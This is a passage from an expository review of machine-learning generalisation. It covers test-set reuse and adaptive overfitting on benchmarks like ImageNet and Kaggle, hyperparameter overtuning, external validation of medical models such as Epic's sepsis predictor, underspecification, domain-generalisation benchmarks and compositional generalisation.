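The assumptions are restrictive in other ways. The target must belong to a generalised Barron space, which extends the limited-oscillation condition discussed earlier to deep networks, and the activation function must be zero at zero and have limited slope. Most importantly, the network must be trained with the path penalty, which is not the usual practice. The theorem therefore covers a case that Nagarajan and Kolter left open, and doesn't explain why networks trained without such a penalty predict well. The bound is also optimal only in the worst case over all targets in the space, so the error for any particular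 target could follow a different curve.

### Uses that a test cannot serve

Someone choosing between finished models on i.i.d. data mostly does not need to know why networks generalise, because they can use held-out data to estimate how well each model predicts. None of the bounds in this section would improve that choice.

But a network must be trained before it can be tested, and training a large one is expensive. A developer would like to know in advance which architecture will work, how much data it needs and whether doubling its size is worth the cost. μP helps with a small part of this. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs, help with another part by extrapolating the average error to larger models, without any agreed explanation of why networks generalise. An explanation would be most valuable where the trend might break, for instance with a new architecture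 or a different kind of data. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* concluded that theorists could not even use two networks' architectures, parameters and training losses to predict which would do better.

A test also needs suitable data, which are sometimes unavailable because the network will be used under future conditions or because the failures of interest are too rare or dangerous to collect. In these cases, two networks with equal held-out scores may behave quite differently, and it would help to know which functions training tends to produce. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* recommends studying how parameters map to functions partly because this would make behaviour outside the training distribution easier to reason about. The theories offer little help with this so far, since the compression bounds and the λ/n prediction both concern new cases from the same source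 as the training data, which is also where held-out tests work best.

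## Replications of benchmark test sets

Ben Recht defends his recipe for choosing models by saying that repeated use hardly ever spoils a test set in practice, though in theory it could do so quickly. The union bound covers any number of models fixed before anyone sees a score, but researchers usually design new models based on the scores of earlier ones. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, where researchers repeatedly use one test set to guide their choice of models until its scores overstate performance on fresh data.

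*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the error in test scores for models fixed in advance and models chosen adaptively. With k models and n test cases, the error is at most about √(log k / n) in the first case but can reach about √(k/n) in the second. For 500 models and 10,000 test cases, these are 2.5 and 22 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

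### How noise can look predictive

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label that amounts to a coin toss. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new cases of this kind. An imaginary analyst then follows a common routine:

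1. She computes how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, first on the training set and then on the holdout set.
2. She keeps the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. She takes the 500 with the strongest training correlations and lets them vote on the label.

About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass the second step by luck. Each has a correlation of roughly 0.015 with the holdout labels, so alone it would predict about 50.6% of them correctly. But these slight advantages add up, and the combined classifier scores over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, as it did not in the earlier example of choosing variables on the full dataset.

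Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. She submits a classifier, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, she gets back the training accuracy and learns only that the holdout accuracy is close to it. Otherwise she gets the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and the algorithm gives only a fixed number of these noisy answers. The answers stay accurate even if the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that she does not overfit too often. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much an output can depend on any single data point. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold than their proof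 requires.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Public benchmarks have no such protection, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect with new test sets built to match the originals as closely as possible.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of them took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images from Flickr, with upload dates close to those of the original images. As in the original project, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidate images and marked those that belonged to a given class. The researchers then ran a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

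Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was close to 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%. A model that scored 90% on the old test set lost about 11 points, and one that scored 95% lost about 7. On ImageNet the slope of the same linear fit was 1.11.

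Recht and colleagues divide each loss of accuracy into three parts. The first is chance, which accounts for only about one percentage point with 10,000 images. The second is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reusing the old test set had inflated scores on it. The third is the distribution gap, which comes from a real difference between the old and new images. The latest models lost less than earlier ones, which suggests that adaptivity was not the main cause, since the latest models came after the most tuning and would otherwise have lost the most.

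Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out the possibility that all models' scores are inflated equally. But a method from before the deep learning era, which researchers had much less opportunity to adapt to ImageNet, also lost 11 points on the new ImageNet test set.

The slopes are slightly weaker evidence than they appear to be, because of an effect that follows from a simple model in the same paper. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. Harder images then lower every classifier's score without changing the ranking, but good classifiers lose fewer points. For example, a shift that takes one classifier from 85% to 74% takes another from 95% to 89%. This effect could mask a small increase in adaptive overfitting among the later classifiers.

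### The dispute over the lost accuracy

The most revealing measurement was the selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted an image as an example of its class. The original ImageNet images had an average frequency of 0.71. Recht and colleagues assembled three new test sets from the same candidates, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
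|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of images alone changed the average accuracy by about 14 points. The result in the first row is puzzling, however, because those images should have been about as easy as the originals.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) attributes most of the drop to a statistical bias in the matching. Each frequency came from the votes of perhaps ten workers, so it was partly luck. If nine out of ten workers accept an image from a large pool of mostly mediocre images, a second group will probably accept it less often. The new images were therefore harder than their recorded frequencies suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the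 bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

A later explanation is that many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet accepts only one label for each, so a model that correctly names a desk may be marked wrong because the label is the laptop on it. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models, considering as many of each model's top guesses as the image had valid labels. The gap between the old and new test sets then shrank substantially. They cite an earlier estimate, from 1,000 images of each set, that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones have more than one valid label. If that is right, the larger share of multi-label images could by itself explain at most 4.4 points of the gap. For multiple labels to explain more than that, the multi-label images in the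 new set would also have to be harder.

The two explanations probably overlap, since workers may well hesitate over a photograph of several objects. Neither involves reuse of the test set. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered lost test images for MNIST, a still older benchmark of handwritten digits, and Mania and colleagues report no overfitting there either.

### Kaggle competitions

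A rebuilt test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new images match the old ones. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by using records from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for all the cases, but until the deadline they see only their public scores, which they can use to improve their models. Kaggle then picks the winner by private score. Because the split is random, the private part serves as a fresh i.i.d. test of models that may have adapted to the public part.

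Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy, and in all but one of the 34 the public and private scores nearly matched. The exception, a contest in which robots had to identify floor surfaces, did not have an i.i.d. split. The largest contest drew over 35,000 submissions and showed no visible overfitting.

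Among the top 10% of submissions, two of the four largest contests showed deviations of about one point, and in one of them the private scores were higher than the public ones. A stricter analysis estimated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than would be expected by chance, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to matter much.

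Apart from the robot contest, the clearest outliers had small test sets. One had 90 public cases, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test cases, and conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse. Kaggle competitors have a special reason to be careful, because a model that has merely adapted to the public cases will lose on the private ones. Researchers who publish on ImageNet face no such final test, so the rebuilt test sets usefully complement the Kaggle study.

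### Why reuse did so little harm

The analyst in the noise experiment combined only the chance patterns in the holdout set that favoured her. Ordinary researchers work with a much narrower range of models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If models with the same accuracies made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 62%.

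This matters because an unusually easy test set raises the scores of similar models by nearly the same amount, so trying all of them adds few chances of a misleading score. The union bound doesn't account for this overlap. For models of typical accuracy fixed in advance, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the 50,000 ImageNet validation images can measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold, to roughly a million. Mania and colleagues also prove that enough similarity improves the guarantee for models chosen adaptively, but they give no comparable figure.

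*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) approaches the question through the length of a model's description. This length is the number of bits needed to tell an expert how to reproduce the model, where the expert knew everything about the field when the test set was created and has been asleep since. The description can leave out the millions of parameters, because the training recipe works from almost any random start. It can refer to momentum, an old training technique, by name, but it has to spell out batch normalisation, which researchers invented later and may have adopted because it did well on this test set.

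At most 2^b models have descriptions of b bits, and the expert's interpretation of each description cannot depend on the test set. The union bound therefore applies to all of them, even if researchers used test results to develop the one they published. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, Arora and Zhang count between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encode English and whether they treat an earlier model as known. Its top-five error on the ImageNet validation set is 4.49%. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 7.39% using the shortest description and 9.49% using the longest.

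These limits allow inflation of perhaps three to five points, but they rule out the collapse that is possible under the worst-case theory. They are also useful where nobody can collect a second test set, as with one-off events such as past stock prices.

### Automated tuning on small validation sets

Some software now tunes settings automatically, and it can do so more persistently than a human researcher. Random search tries settings drawn at random, while Bayesian optimisation uses the validation scores so far to choose the next ones. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) compared the two methods on 64 datasets, with 250 trials per run and 100 runs per dataset.

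Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap between validation and test accuracy over all the settings proposed at a given step of a search, not just the best ones. They did this to separate the effect of adaptivity from the luck involved in picking the best-scoring settings. In random search, this average should stay near zero. In Bayesian optimisation, it rose significantly as the search went on in 41 of 48 classification tasks, but in only three of 16 regression tasks.

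In predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, validation scores overstated the performance of the last settings that Bayesian optimisation proposed by about 0.8 points. For the setting it finally selected, the overstatement was 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for random search, so ordinary luck accounted for most of it.

The conflict with the Kaggle study is smaller than it seems, because these validation sets had only 100 to 500 cases. Even with 5,000 cases, though, the model chosen by Bayesian optimisation was 3.3 times as overfitted as the one chosen by random search. Bayesian optimisation still found better models, although its scores were less trustworthy. Schröder's thesis of the same title (2024) reports that using Thresholdout inside the optimiser reduced the overfitting by 12%, but the selected models performed 0.3% worse, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants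 a good model.

Selection itself can go wrong when data are scarce. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs, most of them with random search, and checked whether the final setting was worse than one the software had earlier ranked best. Excluding runs where tuning hardly improved anything, this didn't happen in about 60% of cases. In about 10%, the final setting did worse on test data than the first one tried.

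In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tuned hyperparameters on the test set, which textbooks forbid, to measure how much this inflates results. They trained 36,000 networks in searches of 30 random settings each, and compared the network with the best validation score in each search to the one with the best test score. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score inflated the average result by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and both methods picked the same network in 48% of searches. On a small dataset of paraphrases, the inflation was 1.0 to 1.6 points. Across five benchmarks, the rankings changed only by two swaps, each between adjacent entries too close to tell apart.

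Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to feel free to tune on the test set, as long as they report it. Their evidence supports this for comparisons in which everyone tunes this way, but not for adaptive searches or years of reuse by a whole community, which the experiment doesn't cover.

### Rankings, scores and abilities

Moritz Hardt concludes in his book on benchmarks that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of any single model. Noisy labels, for example, can make scores inaccurate without changing the ranking. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random. A model that is truly right 90% of the time will score 82%, because it matches 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 74%.

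According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it is best for benchmark builders to collect only one label per case when annotators are unreliable, which presumably leaves more money for additional cases. But a buyer who needs to know whether a system errs on 3% or 13% of cases would want more careful labels. Claims that a machine has overtaken humans also depend on the absolute score, and the three ImageNet versions show how much that score can vary when only the choice of images changes.

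Freiesleben and Zezulka raise the separate question of construct validity, i.e. whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. They describe benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, since a new method earns recognition largely by beating the previous best score. This worked very well in protein structure prediction, which earned a Nobel Prize in 2024. The score there compares a predicted structure with a measured one, so it comes close to what biologists want to know. An ImageNet score is further from "recognising objects", because it also rewards guessing which of several objects the annotators had in mind.

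A replication cannot show whether a benchmark has construct validity, because it copies the source and labelling rules of the original. A network that relies on a feature that merely accompanies the correct label, as the sticker detector in the warehouse does, will therefore keep its place in the ranking. Replications also depend on the test cases having stayed out of the training data, which is hard to ensure for language models trained on web text.

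## Field studies of validated models on new data

Models lost accuracy even on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which closely imitated the original. The data often changes more in everyday use, for example when a model is used at another hospital with different patients, scanners and practices. Medicine has some of the best records of how models perform after such changes, because hospitals document patient outcomes and can test models that others built.

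Most medical studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. The first version of the model is a form of logistic regression and the second combines many decision trees, so neither is a neural network. But the guarantee from testing on held-out data is the same for every type of model, so its limits also apply to neural networks.

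The best evidence concerns the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. On AUC, the developer's figures held up well. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, and the new study found values from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

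The sites still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those thresholds, 13% of the flagged patients in Michigan and 25% of those at Emory had sepsis. The model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival, and worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

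The first version did worse on the same patients, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Local tuning may explain part of the improvement, but Epic had also changed the type of model and some of the inputs. All four sites tuned the new version, so the study can't show how it would have performed without tuning.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, so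 it added little to the doctors' own judgement.

New patients explain only part of the drop in accuracy. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Much of the drop therefore came from changing what counted as a correct prediction, and Epic could not have discovered that part by testing on more held-out patients labelled in the old way.

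The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults, which found that some of the information the model uses becomes available only when clinicians already suspect sepsis. A model that relies on data reflecting doctors' suspicions can rank past patients very well without giving anyone an early warning.

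According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. A hospital that bought the model could not have known from Epic's figures where in this range its own result would fall.

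### A network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same architecture on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both together, and used the Indiana images only for testing. For NIH and Mount Sinai, they kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data so that no network could score well by recognising a patient.

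| Training images | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The drops in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in the third row is not. The single-source networks also did clearly worse on each other's images. The NIH network scored 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717 on NIH images.

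The pneumonia network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but its advantage over the networks trained on one source came mostly from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without any information about the lungs. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. On each hospital's images separately, the pneumonia network trained on both sources scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one source.

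To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between them. When both samples had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. With the unequal rates, a network that ignored the hospital would probably have scored lower on the held-out images, so choosing by held-out score would have favoured the wrong network.

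The Indiana results are imprecise (the 95% interval around the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, an image could count as positive if the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Pooling the two sources did not visibly reduce performance in Indiana, where the pooled network had the highest AUC of the three, but it made the held-out score a much worse guide to performance there.

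Performance can also drop within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on a dataset that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on one that continued to January 2022. The two collection periods overlap, though, so time may not be the only cause.

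### Losses in other fields

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the test cases come from new places, times, users or other sources, or from groups that are rare in training. They point out that a simple comparison of old and new data can mislead. If a network learns to find wheat heads in European fields and does badly in North America, the American fields may just be harder, for instance because the wheat grows more densely. Where possible, they therefore compared two networks on the same new data, one of which had some data from the new source in its training set. Five of their results are:

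| Task | What is new | Score with familiar sources | Score with new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites (worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

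The animal scores are averaged over species, with rare and common species weighted equally, and the other scores are percentage accuracies. On the datasets where Koh and colleagues could compare two networks on the same new data, the one trained partly on data from the new source did well on both old and new sources. This means the new cases were not inherently too hard for these networks.

A classifier of toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate overall but only 56.0% accurate on the demographic group where it did worst, even though the training data included that group.

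Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops, so these figures do not show how common such losses are. They also list realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and judging whether Yelp reviews from new users or years are favourable. A change of source is still a reason to test a model again, even though it doesn't always lower accuracy.

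### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In the X-ray study, the wrong behaviour improved scores on the held-out images. Held-out scores can also fail to separate good models from bad ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. These models may behave quite differently on other data, and the procedure gives no reason to prefer one of them.

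D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. In one case they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 75.9% on the standard images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between networks, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two of these networks would typically differ by almost three points on the pixelated images, and their accuracy on the standard images was almost no help in predicting which would do better.

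The spread depends on the test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Pairs of networks gave different answers on 51% of those images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. The high error rate on ObjectNet, about 74%, helps explain this disagreement, since two networks can both be wrong and still give different answers.

In another case, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early large language model, from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 resulting models correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman, and measured how strongly each model's gender associations correlated with the share of women in each profession. These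 correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Models that relied heavily on gender were hardly more accurate than those that did not, so a developer could have chosen a model with weaker stereotypes and lost almost no accuracy.

Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the seed, also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007).

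A drop in accuracy that depends on the random seed is a bigger problem for the argument from cross-validation than a uniform drop. If all networks lost ten points in a new setting, the one with the best held-out score would still be the best choice. When the drop depends on the seed, someone has to measure it for the particular network that will be used.

### Validation when a shift is expected

An ordinary random split puts images from every hospital into both the training set and the validation set. For a network that will be used at new hospitals, cross-validation that leaves out one whole hospital at a time is a better test. The same method works for regions, cameras or periods, though with periods it makes sense to train on earlier ones and test on later ones.

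Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that cross-validation that leaves out whole domains assumes that the old and new domains are drawn from one larger population of domains. If hospitals are drawn this way, the sample size that matters for the average error across them is the number of hospitals, not the number of patients. For a finished network tested at five new hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 61 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many patients each hospital has. Hospitals may resemble each other much more than in this worst case, but five of them provide little evidence that they do.

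A careful procedure might go like this:

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use, and split the data by that unit. Keep all the data from one patient together.
2. Use some units for training, others for choosing settings, and others again for the final test. Koh and colleagues do this with camera traps, for example.
3. Train the chosen design with several seeds. Report the spread, and the results for the worst groups as well as the average.
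4. Before relying on the model in a new place, test it there on cases with trustworthy labels.

The fourth step restores the ordinary held-out guarantee, at least until conditions in the new place change too. It works best if the model first runs without showing alerts to doctors. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that alerts could prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Both count towards the study's definition of sepsis, so a model could appear more accurate because doctors reacted to its alerts. Recorded sepsis cases did not change noticeably at their four sites, so a large effect of this kind is less likely there.

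Importance weighting can adjust the validation score when the new place is known and shares its inputs with the old data. If the place is unknown, developers might want a training method that is robust to shifts in general. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of such methods, most of which look for patterns that hold across all the training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested eight of them against ordinary training, which simply minimises the average error, in a framework called DomainBed. It contains seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time for testing, gave every method the same architecture and the same number of attempts at tuning, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They also compared three kinds of validation data:

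| Validation data | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of every training domain | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Data from the hidden domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% |

The figures are average accuracies on the hidden domains. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and ordinary training with a large network and varied distortions of the training images beat earlier published results. Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS, where three specialised methods generally failed to help except on the toxic comments, where one raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%.

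The validation data mattered at least as much as the method. Invariant risk minimisation ranked eighth of nine methods when the validation data was a random sample from the training domains, and second when it came from the hidden domain. Most of that improvement came from one artificial dataset of handwritten digits, coloured so that the link between colour and label differed between domains.

Leaving out whole domains led to worse choices than a random split, even though it imitates the final test more closely. The coloured digits again explain most of the difference. Without them, ordinary training would average about 69.5% with the random split and 68.7% with domains left out. The remaining gap may come from a shortage of domains. In a collection of four, one is hidden for the final test and another is left out for validation, so each trial network can learn from only two.

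The result also concerns choosing a model, which is a separate task from estimating its accuracy. A random split may pick a decent network, but its score measures accuracy on the domains in the training data. Testing a pneumonia detector on data from a hospital left out of training gives a better idea of how it will do in Indiana.

In Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho calls the usual practice "completely broken" for studying distribution shifts, because designers can use their knowledge of the test distribution when they choose an algorithm. Even looking at a few accuracies reveals information about a distribution that is supposed to be unknown. Cho wants researchers to state which kind of shift they mean and to choose an algorithm before they test it on any benchmark.

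DomainBed limits the leak within its own experiments by evaluating each method on the hidden domain only 20 times, and it labels the results as invalid for benchmarking. But the datasets are public, and the inventors of the methods had worked with several of them for years. Cho's objection therefore casts doubt on claims that a method is robust to unknown shifts. It weakens the negative finding less, because the specialised methods gained almost nothing even though their inventors' familiarity with the datasets should have helped.

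### Where accuracy carries over

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues highlighted that, across many different models, accuracy before a shift in the data is often strongly correlated with accuracy after it, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set had already shown. Where a plot of the two accuracies for all the models falls close to a line, this supports choosing models by held-out score.

The seed experiments show one limit of the pattern. A line can fit very well across models whose accuracies range from 60% to 85% and still be useless for choosing among 50 networks whose accuracies differ by a fraction of a point.

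The pattern can also break when models learn from different kinds of data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that models with the same kind of training fall on a common line, but that changing the training data can move them to another line. They studied CLIP, a type of network that learns from images and their captions on the web. CLIP was known for handling sketches, paintings and other "renditions" that earlier networks handled poorly, and they wanted to know whether this was simply because its training data contained many of them.

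They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a collection of about 200 million images. Then they trained one CLIP network on these photographs and another on a random sample of the same size, an estimated 8 to 14% of which were renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
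|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The network that scored better on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, and accuracy on photographs hardly changed. They conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

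Someone who wants to classify sketches benefits from the gain, whatever its cause. Broad training data make many cases familiar that would otherwise have been new, and this has probably improved reliability more than any of the specialised methods. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, networks trained on a much larger image collection before ImageNet scored 52% on ObjectNet, compared with 26% for ordinary networks, and 56% on the pixelated images, compared with 20%. These networks were also larger, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. Their results still varied between seeds, and on images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary networks.

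The benefit is much weaker for kinds of input that are missing from the broad data. In the experiments with CLIP, networks trained only on photographs were roughly 40% as accurate on most sets of renditions as networks trained on an equally large random sample, and this ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. Training on more photographs did, however, reduce the number of renditions a network needed to reach a given accuracy. If the same holds for medical images, a hospital with an unusual scanner could gain more from a modest number of its own labelled scans than from millions of additional scans from elsewhere.

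## Controlled experiments on new combinations of known parts

Broad training data cover many cases, but no dataset can contain every combination of familiar things. Suppose ten attributes describe each picture, and each attribute has ten possible values. A network has only 100 values to learn, but they form 10¹⁰ combinations. Ten million training pictures cover at most one combination in a thousand.

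The test score from a random split doesn't show how the network handles two values that never occur together in training. If all combinations are equally common, nearly every held-out picture shows a new one. But each pair of values, such as a red object on a blue floor, occurs about 100,000 times in training, and the most similar training picture usually matches the held-out picture on eight of the ten attributes. Real collections are much more uneven, so many held-out pictures repeat common combinations. To test unseen pairs, researchers have to keep chosen combinations out of the training data, which is easiest with artificial data.

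### An argument from 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and attributed it to a mechanism that follows rules to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. In their view, neural networks merely associate things, so a network could learn one sentence without the other.

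Paul Smolensky replied with a way to build such structure out of vectors, the lists of numbers that networks compute with. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, explains the problem his method addresses. If the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 3), adding them gives (2, 4) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats.

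Smolensky's method, the tensor product, also gives each role in the sentence a vector, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a table, and adding these tables together gives the table for the sentence. For "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, the first column is the vector for "cats", (2, 1), and the second is the vector for "dogs", (0, 3). For "dogs chase cats", the columns swap. A later layer can read the subject from the first column, even if that word has never been a subject before.

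So suitable networks exist. As with universal approximation, it is a separate question whether training finds them.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

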